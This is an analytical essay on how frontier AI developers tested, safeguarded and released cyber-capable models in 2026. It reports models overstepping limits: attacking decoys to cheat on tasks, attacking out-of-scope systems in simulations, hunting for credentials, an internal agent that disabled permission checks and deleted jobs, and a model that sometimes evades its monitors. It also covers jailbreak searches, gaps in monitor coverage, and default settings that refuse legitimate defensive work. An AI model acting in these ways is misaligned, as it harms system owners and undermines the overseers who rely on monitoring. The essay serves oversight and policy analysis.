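Anthropic also makes its models' answers less useful for training other models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it gives users summaries of its models' reasoning, and for Fable 5 it shortens some of the text the model writes between the steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on Fable 5's output. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved in coding and cyber ability, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic wrote that the defences were "not yet highly robust" against deliberate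 attempts to get round them.

These measures can also hinder legitimate outside testing. An evaluator who sends thousands of automated requests may look like someone trying to copy the model. If the developer then quietly weakens the answers, the evaluator will underestimate the model. Summaries can hide reasoning that would show a safety researcher why a model misbehaved. The developer should therefore exempt approved evaluators from these measures and confirm in writing that they received the model's normal output.

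Meserole warned that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* repeats this claim in summarising Anthropic's post. The claim is certainly true of classifiers, because training on a model's answers doesn't copy them. It is less clear for trained refusals. A copy could learn to refuse if its training data included refusals, but a company that wants a capable model has an obvious reason to leave them out. The company could also add its own safety training. Nobody appears to have published an independent test comparing the refusals of the accused companies' models with those of the originals, so a reviewer should treat the loss of safeguards as likely but unmeasured.

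### The leak of the Mythos drafts

In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a large collection of unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, where anyone could search for them online. Anthropic blamed human error in the settings of its content management system, the software it uses to publish its website.

The draft described a model more capable than any Anthropic had released, warned that it posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks, and described a plan to give defenders access first. Anthropic then had to confirm that it was testing such a model, about two weeks before the formal announcement in April. The public heard about the risks before it could read the company's evidence or see which partners would get access.

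The harm was mostly to the company, because a draft announcement doesn't help anyone attack a computer. The same mistake with a list of unpatched flaws would have been far worse. A reviewer should check that such lists are never kept in publishing systems.

Anthropic also had trouble protecting access to the model itself. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to several Anthropic models, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

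### Reporting the flaws a model finds

When a test reveals a zero-day, testers normally follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maintainer privately, allow time for a fix, and publish the details only after users have had a chance to install it. OpenAI followed this practice with the browser and operating-system flaws that Astra found.

Irregular is also reporting the zero-days from its own tests of Astra to the parties concerned. It has withheld the technical details but described some of the affected products in general terms. They include a widely used open-source database, where the flaw affected several versions, including the latest, and an up-to-date mobile device. This is a good compromise because readers learn how serious the findings are, while attackers still have to find the flaws themselves.

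Irregular could safely have added how many flaws it reported and how many the maintainers had fixed. Those numbers matter for release because anyone who gets the same model may be able to find the same flaws again. Suppose testers report 60 serious flaws and the maintainers can fix five a week. If the developer releases the model after two weeks, 50 flaws are still open, and only the safeguards prevent a malicious user from using the model to find them. Fixing them all would take 12 weeks, and users would need longer to install the fixes. Developers should know the state of these fixes before they choose a release date.

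### The cryptography findings

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maintainer can issue a fix. If the weakness is in the mathematics behind an encryption method, everyone who uses the method may have to replace it, which can take years.

Anthropic published its first cryptographic findings because they put nobody in immediate danger. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption standards. It had first shown the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

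Two days later, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. A long delay could therefore expose information sent today.

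The announcement did not make clear whether it referred to Anthropic's published papers. The lack of detail led to speculation that RSA, a common encryption method, was broken or that banks would be vulnerable within weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts urged calm and said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

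In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

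The companies or the government could have separated the secret findings from the published ones on 2 December. That would have removed one cause of alarm without helping attackers. Whether to name the affected encryption methods is a harder choice, because the names would help users decide what to replace first but also show hostile researchers where to look. The official advice is to move to post-quantum cryptography in any case, so there is a reasonable argument for withholding the names for now.

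Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This is better evidence of how seriously they take the findings than any description of the threat, because the change is expensive and they would be unlikely to rush it if they thought the threat was remote.

### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request for a pause, but wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. The joint statement doesn't mention a request or announce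 a pause. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA had since disputed that it is slowing AI.

VandeHei adds that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is consistent with the joint statement's assurance that there is no immediate threat, but much less comforting. Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work.

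The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser accepts that researchers must be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. Cryptography became strong because people spent decades publicly trying to break it. A pause at a few American companies would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, but it would delay defenders in learning of them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the field, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

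The main question is whether a pause could last long enough to be useful. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the move. A pause of a few months would help them little, and someone else would very likely make the same discoveries within nine years. Goldwasser is therefore right about a general halt.

The case for keeping the work within a small team is stronger. A document that explains how to weaken widely used encryption is worth stealing, and Anthropic has admitted that states could probably steal even its model weights. Limiting the number of readers and copies would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research.

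The NSA is an awkward choice to oversee such a team because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it might want to exploit a weakness that it should help repair. In this case, it did warn the public, and VandeHei reports that it acted sooner than the companies had expected. Independent cryptographers with security clearance should still see the findings, so that people who might benefit from keeping a finding secret don't make that decision alone.

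### What outside reviewers still need to see

Secrecy protects the public when the withheld detail would help someone cause harm and the danger is still present. This applies to instructions for using an unrepaired flaw and to specific weaknesses in a developer's monitoring. Anthropic removed descriptions of such weaknesses from its public risk report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. But a company that withholds the number of tests a model took, the number it passed or the number of flaws still awaiting repair is mainly protecting itself, because those figures would rarely help an attacker.

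Other information falls between these cases. The dates of the cryptographic discoveries might help a rival estimate how quickly it could repeat them, but they would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone. Training methods are mostly commercial secrets, yet an evaluator may need to know whether the training data included the test questions. A trusted reviewer could see both kinds of information privately, as METR did with Anthropic's redacted text.

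Some secret findings are easier to check than others. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone with the code could verify the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to verify, because even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. Reviewers therefore need specialist knowledge and enough time, as well as permission to read the files.

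The government's own decisions also need some scrutiny. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he likens its role to "a secret regulatory regime". But in July a White House official said that companies needed no permission to release a model. Officials may have to withhold the evidence behind a decision, but disclosing that they made one would probably not help an attacker.

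Before release, a developer should give its outside reviewers:

- a list of everything it has withheld from the public report, with the reason for each item and a date for reconsidering it;
- the original test results and the full text of the redacted passages;
- a dated record of each serious flaw, showing when the developer found it, when it told the maintainer and whether a fix is available;
- written permission to say publicly that a redaction is unjustified or that the public report is misleading, without revealing the secret itself.

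## Testing safeguards and deciding who gets access

Capability tests show what a model can do with its safeguards off. Before release, a developer also has to find out how much of that ability an unvetted user could get with the safeguards on, and decide which users should have some safeguards lifted. Fewer people can safely have access to the model if its safeguards are weaker.

### The layers between a user and the model

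OpenAI's system card describes several layers of protection around Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse cyber requests that its policy forbids. A fast classifier also checks every conversation for cyber or biological content and passes anything relevant to a slower model, the safety reasoner, which blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If these detect that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to block it.

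A patient attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI defends against this through account enforcement. When an account triggers enough warnings, OpenAI can watch it more closely, suspend it, or switch it to a stricter setting in which Astra refuses most dual-use work. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each customer's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one customer without cutting off the whole business.

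This kind of enforcement requires records. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data for its most capable models. It had to look across many requests to catch several attacks that used a customer's compromised account or key. The change disadvantages customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data.

Identity checks determine which users can have the other safeguards relaxed. A developer that verifies a security team's employer and purpose can allow requests from that team that it would refuse from unverified users.

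Some misuse becomes visible only after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

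If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, the method would flag 78 of them, but its 1% error rate means it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so a flag justifies a closer look but is a poor reason to ban anyone. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both miss.

### Why a refusal rate is not the system's failure rate

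OpenAI tested Astra's refusals on a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts, with the other safeguards off. Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% interval 88.4–94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9–64.1%). Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many prompts as Sol.

The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over Sol. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so Sol was likely to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, in case Astra had only learned the habits of the attackers it trained against.

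The 8.5% is not the rate at which Astra gives harmful cyber help in practice. Most users never send an adversarial prompt, and those who do also have to get past the classifiers. With one classifier behind the refusals, the chance that an adversarial prompt succeeds is:

P(success) = P(refusal fails) × P(classifier misses, given that the refusal failed)

Suppose the classifier misses 10% of these prompts. If its mistakes are independent of the model's, 0.85% of the prompts succeed. But if the prompts that fool the model also tend to fool the classifier, up to 8.5% succeed, and at that maximum the classifier adds nothing. The developer can find out how much the failures overlap only by testing the layers together. OpenAI says it trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike.

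Developers still need to test each layer alone. A combined failure rate of 0.85% could come from two fairly good layers, or from one excellent layer in front of a useless one. The second arrangement would offer no protection once attackers beat the excellent layer or an employee switched it off by mistake.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 59% chance of at least one success. If each attempt has a 0.85% chance, ten attempts give only an 8% chance, but 100 attempts give 57%. Account enforcement helps by limiting how many times someone can try. But a serious attack takes many steps, so one harmful answer is rarely enough.

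To reflect this, OpenAI ran a harder test in which attackers adapt over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. It did better than earlier models, but this test also left out the production classifiers.

Stronger safeguards usually block more legitimate work too. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested Astra on biology requests with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Anthropic found a similar problem after launching Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a classifier to block many fewer harmless requests. Reviewers therefore need the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful ones.

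### What the search for bypasses found

A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without having to be redesigned for each one. OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

It tested Astra's full set of safeguards by rerunning known jailbreaks, varying them systematically and searching automatically for new ones. One measured part of the automated testing used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models.

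The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on the benchmark, but the search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations and says it is still testing them against new attacks.

Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model do enough of what the policies forbid and leave it capable enough to do the work, which OpenAI judged with ExploitBench. A jailbreak that worked on only one request, or that made the model much less competent, might not count. This is a sensible way to rank severity, but the result doesn't show that the firms found no jailbreaks at all.

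OpenAI's internal testers and the outside firms probably got different results because they had different access. Much of the internal testing used Astra's chain of thought and the private safeguard policies, which help a tester understand why an attempt failed. The outside firms were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which is more than an ordinary user learns. Their position was closer to a real attacker's, but a real attacker can keep trying for months after launch. A reviewer should ask how many hours each firm spent and how close its best attempt came to succeeding.

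The choice of outside tester matters too. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August risk report that the UK's AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met its goal of building an internal method that could match or exceed the combined findings of its hundreds of bug-bounty participants. That comparison covered biological weapons classifiers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's cyber testing is equally good.

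Together, the published results are fairly good evidence that Astra's safeguards would frustrate a criminal with a few days to work. They are much weaker evidence that the safeguards would frustrate a state with a full-time team, especially since OpenAI's own search succeeded before the fixes.

### When a safeguard is not running

Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off on contractor platforms for eleven months. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing alerted the staff who would normally review flagged conversations. Refusal rates would not reveal this weakness, though the gap is not direct evidence about cyber misuse.

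Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check what people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is only partly reassuring, because a model chose which transcripts people would read. Anthropic rightly concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. It also raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

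The same platforms had another failure in April. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview used a model without blocking biological classifiers, so the access control mistake also removed a safeguard.

The August report also disclosed a failure inside Anthropic. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

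Even a working monitor can cover very little traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists one category of internal traffic, in which models use tools through the company's programming interface, where the monitor checks only 0.2%, so a single dangerous conversation has a one in 500 chance of review.

A simple check would catch many of these gaps. The developer can use every route to the model, including contractors' platforms, partners' accounts and internal tools, to send harmless test messages that every classifier should flag. If a test message goes unflagged, or a classifier that usually flags many messages flags none for a day, someone should investigate. Running this check daily would probably have revealed the eleven-month gap within a day or two.

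### Testing for unauthorised actions

Refusals and identity checks do little to stop a model that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest user. To test for this behavior, OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face breach, and planted decoys in the surrounding systems. Attacking a decoy would let the model cheat, so a well-behaved model should leave the decoys alone even if it keeps failing at the task.

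At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of cases. In a later run of a slightly updated test, Sol tried to exploit a decoy in 59.6% of cases and Astra never did.

OpenAI did not train Astra on decoys like these, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks during training. The result is therefore some evidence that good behaviour carried over to a new situation. But the test used only two kinds of planted service, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero here does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

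AISI's simulated tests support that warning. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so Astra could not reach anything real. The table shows how often it attacked software projects outside the task.

| What the instructions said about the internet | Runs with attacks outside the task | Rate |
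|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 499 | 12% |
| More explicitly off limits | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

Clear instructions made the behaviour about 30 times rarer, which is a strong reason to write them. But at the remaining rate of 0.4%, a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would still expect about 40 attacks. In a subset of runs likely to produce the behaviour, Astra's reasoning always addressed what the task allowed, so it had not simply overlooked the limits. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

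The main limit of AISI's result is that Astra frequently suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only systems that it correctly believes are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. AISI is investigating this, but notes that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model that attacks only systems it believes are fake could still attack real ones.

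The same problem affects favourable results. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days and found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI also tested the models in a more ordinary setting. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and counted flags for serious unauthorised behaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, but Astra received more than Sol for searching for login credentials, which is concerning because Astra can break into computers.

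If Astra oversteps, OpenAI relies on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests that arrive without a record of the conversation. Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI calls good alignment the main protection and monitoring a second layer. On that view, AISI's 12% is the more important of the two headline results, because it shows the main protection failing in a plausible situation that OpenAI's decoy test did not cover.

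### Five forms of release

Once the developer knows how strong the safeguards are, it can choose how widely to offer the model.

| Form | Who gains | Who is left out | How access can leak | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Withheld**, such as Anthropic's Model 2 | The developer's own staff | Everyone else | Theft and insiders | Yes, and it can still release the model later |
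| **Vetted defenders only**, such as Project Glasswing | Selected organisations and the people who use their software | Most small organisations and independent researchers | Stolen logins, contractors and shared keys | Largely, but users keep what they have already learned |
| **Tiered**, such as Astra with Daybreak | The public for ordinary work, vetted users for advanced security work | Defenders who cannot pass the checks | Hijacked or misused vetted accounts, and jailbreaks | Yes, one tier at a time |
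| **General**, such as Fable 5 | All customers | People in blocked countries, and defenders whose work the classifiers stop | Jailbreaks, false accounts and distillation | Largely, but distilled copies remain |
| **Open-weight**, such as GLM 5.3 | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only people without the hardware | There is no barrier left to leak through | No |

Withholding a model can give its developer time to build safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its newest model on 30 November to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A withheld model still carries risk, since the developer's staff may use it. The Next Web notes that Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal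 use, has not undergone the company's full set of pre-release tests.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release because it keeps control of the weights. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after the export-control letter, and customers lost a tool they relied on. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better refusal system but cannot make users install it.

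Open release has benefits that other forms of release lack. A hospital can run the model on private code without sending it to another company, and researchers can examine the model's workings without asking permission. Defenders in countries that American developers exclude can also use it. These are good reasons to publish the weights of most models, but when a model can find and exploit unknown flaws, attackers get the same benefits.

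### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join them, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

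This selection protects many people by giving access to only a few. When a partner repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small water companies that could never have joined. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) later reported that defenders had found more than 33,000 with Claude, but did not specify how many came from Glasswing.

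Still, Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools. Two hundred partners are at most 0.1% of that number. A partner's update doesn't help a small organisation that writes its own software or has misconfigured someone else's. Anthropic also decides who is important enough to join, and it has a commercial interest in those relationships.

In its June announcement, Anthropic wrote that general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. When the export-control letter arrived ten days later, Fable 5 was already in use, and classifiers were the main difference between it and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic may have finished the classifiers in the meantime. A reviewer should ask which test results led Anthropic to change its position so quickly.

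### Daybreak and the price of a cautious default

OpenAI chose a tiered release for Astra. Anyone can use the model for ordinary work, while people doing advanced security work apply through Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Individual members must turn on extra account security, or they get the standard model.

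OpenAI measured what each group can do. The most revealing task is exploit validation, in which a defender builds a working demonstration to prove that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. The work is almost identical to the first part of an attack.

| Task completed | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploit validation** | 2.4% | 92% | 5% | 90% |
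| **Authorised attack exercises** | 7.4% | 76.9% | 8% | 66% |

Of 1,000 legitimate validation tasks, a vetted defender would complete about 920 with Astra and an unvetted one about 24. The default setting would therefore keep honest defenders without the right credentials from completing about 896 tasks that vetted defenders could complete. OpenAI acknowledged before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

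The benefit is that a malicious stranger also has very little success with such requests, but much now depends on the vetting. Someone who hijacks a Daybreak Blue account raises their success rate from 2.4% to 92% without having to find a jailbreak. OpenAI noted that the ExploitBench results in its 1 September announcement are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so vetted users can draw on much of the ability that led OpenAI to call the model Critical.

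OpenAI has kept some limits on this tier. It still monitors vetted users, and in a separate evaluation of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%. OpenAI's threat model includes stolen trusted identities and vetted people who work outside their approved scope. A reviewer should therefore try to get a false applicant approved, and measure how soon staff notice when a vetted account starts working on systems its owner has no permission to test.

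On balance, the tiered approach suits a model like Astra better than a single setting, which would either refuse nearly all exploit validation or offer it to any criminal who paid for access. The fairness of the tiered approach depends on how quickly OpenAI approves ordinary applicants. If a small hospital's security team waits three months for approval while a bank waits a week, the organisation that most needs help will be using the 2.4% version in the meantime.

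### Whether restriction buys enough time

The usual case for restricted access is that it gives defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Glasswing was meant to get important software fixed before that happened.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this head start at 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If that lag holds, downloadable models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview, announced in April, by about October or November, and would reach Astra's level around March or April 2027. A lag measured across many models may not hold for any particular one, but these dates are a reasonable basis for planning.

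The estimate also casts doubt on the opinion in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* that the open-weight GLM 5.3 was already as capable as Mythos 5. Customers had Mythos 5 in June, so if that opinion were right, GLM 5.3 would have lagged it by about two months.

Critics of restriction can fairly say that six or seven months, or about 28 weeks, is very little time. Glasswing's partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by June. To fix them all in that time, maintainers would have to repair about 360 a week, and users would then have to install the updates. Fixing 33,000 flaws would mean repairing nearly 1,200 a week. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck, so giving the model to more people who find flaws would do little to speed up that work. Paying for more people to check and repair flaws might help much more.

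Limiting exploit development to vetted users also does not prevent the attacks that criminals already carry out with ordinary models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and argues that AI adds more risk by making every stage of an attack faster and cheaper than by developing exploits. A gang could still use a public model to sort stolen data or write convincing emails.

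Restricting access can still help even though the lag is short. The earliest repairs are probably the most valuable, because maintainers can start with the flaws that are easiest to find and affect the most people. Restriction may also lengthen the lag, since competitors cannot easily distil a model they cannot use. And criminals who have to wait for an open-weight model will be attacking software that defenders have already searched for flaws with a model at least as good.

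By the same argument, developers should keep defenders out only for a limited time. Once anyone can download a model of equal ability, attackers no longer need the restricted one, and the restriction mainly hurts small organisations that lack the staff to run an open model themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview has roughly reached that point. Developers should say in advance what will end a restriction, such as fixes for a stated share of the known serious flaws, or an open-weight model that matches the restricted one on an agreed test. They can keep monitoring for misuse after that, because monitoring burdens honest users far less than exclusion does.

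The same lag is a strong reason not to publish the weights of a model like Astra at launch. Publishing them would cut the defenders' 28 weeks to zero, and the developer could not take them back. If the developer waits until comparable open-weight models exist, publishing gives attackers little they don't already have.

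## Making the release decision

After the tests, someone has to decide how to release the model and accept the remaining risk. At the leading developers, that person usually works for the company that will profit from the release, while the specialists who know the evidence best mostly advise.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests on every covered model and compare the results with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert trials. It can weigh all the available evidence, so the scores do not bind it.

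If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the residual risk, and any weaknesses in the evidence. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a narrower release.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can act without the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". A rule against endless delay is reasonable, but this one lets an executive release a model while the group is still asking for tests.

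Only the board can reverse that executive's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. However, the framework does not require the executive to consult the board before a release. If the board objected afterward, OpenAI could withdraw the model but could not undo what users had already done with it.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they might notice if an executive had overruled the group. The public might not notice, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but not the group's recommendation. In its 1 September post on Astra, OpenAI did not mention the group or identify who had accepted the residual risk.

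### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together, on a different schedule from its launches. The first two came out in February and August, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers in between. Anthropic can also update its assessment of a single model between reports, and it revised its approach to these updates in May. Anyone reviewing one launch should look for such an update, because the latest full report may be older than the model.

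Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its short public summary of the changes doesn't mention any change to who decides, but it may be incomplete, so a reviewer should ask who makes the decision now.

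The Trust gained some influence over the evidence in April 2026. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. None of these powers lets it veto a launch. Its strongest power is appointing directors, which works too slowly to stop a particular release.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff must write a safety case for a model that reaches one of the framework's capability levels. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards are good enough. A corporate governance body must accept it before general release. As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement, but outsiders cannot tell how independent the body is from the executives who want to launch the model.

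| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who else could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Safety Advisory Group, and outside experts if the group wants them | Chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| **Anthropic** | Staff who assess the risks, and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | The board; the Trust only through the directors it appoints |
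| **Google DeepMind** | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | Google's senior management |

No outside evaluator has a vote at any of the three companies. The American state laws do not give one to a regulator either.

### Astra's 27 days

Astra was the first model that OpenAI took through this process at the Critical level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the warning |
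|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused work that did not meet stricter controls | 0 |
| **18 August** | Reported a two-week training pause, with its largest planned run still on hold | 11 |
| **28 August** | Restarted the large run | 21 |
| **1 September** | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient | 25 |
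| **3 September** | Began the release and published the system card | 27 |

The run OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, not the model it released six days later. So OpenAI resumed work on a stronger model four days before it told the public that the current one was Critical. It said new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and it kept some smaller experiments on hold.

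In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, so OpenAI made its most serious release decision so far under the existing framework.

Twenty-seven days may have been enough for OpenAI's own staff, who had been strengthening cyber safeguards with each launch since February. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Those testers had access before the public did, but Apollo Research, for one, had only three days.

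Everyone else learned that Astra was Critical two days before its release began. They had a post with some benchmark scores, a refusal rate and a short account of attacks on two unnamed products, but they could not repeat the tests, try the model or read the system card, which OpenAI withheld until launch. An independent specialist would have had to find any flaw in OpenAI's argument from the post alone and persuade the company of it in those two days.

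OpenAI released Astra gradually. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". That gave outsiders slightly longer to read the system card before most users had access, but far too little time for a serious independent test. The UK's AISI published its Zero Energy results for Astra 89 days after the release began.

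OpenAI could have given the early organisations access on 3 September and waited two more weeks before opening the model to everyone else. Many of the defenders who most urgently needed the model would have lost little, and outside specialists would have had time to question the safeguards. Ordinary customers would have waited longer, but that seems a small drawback given that this was the first model at the framework's highest level.

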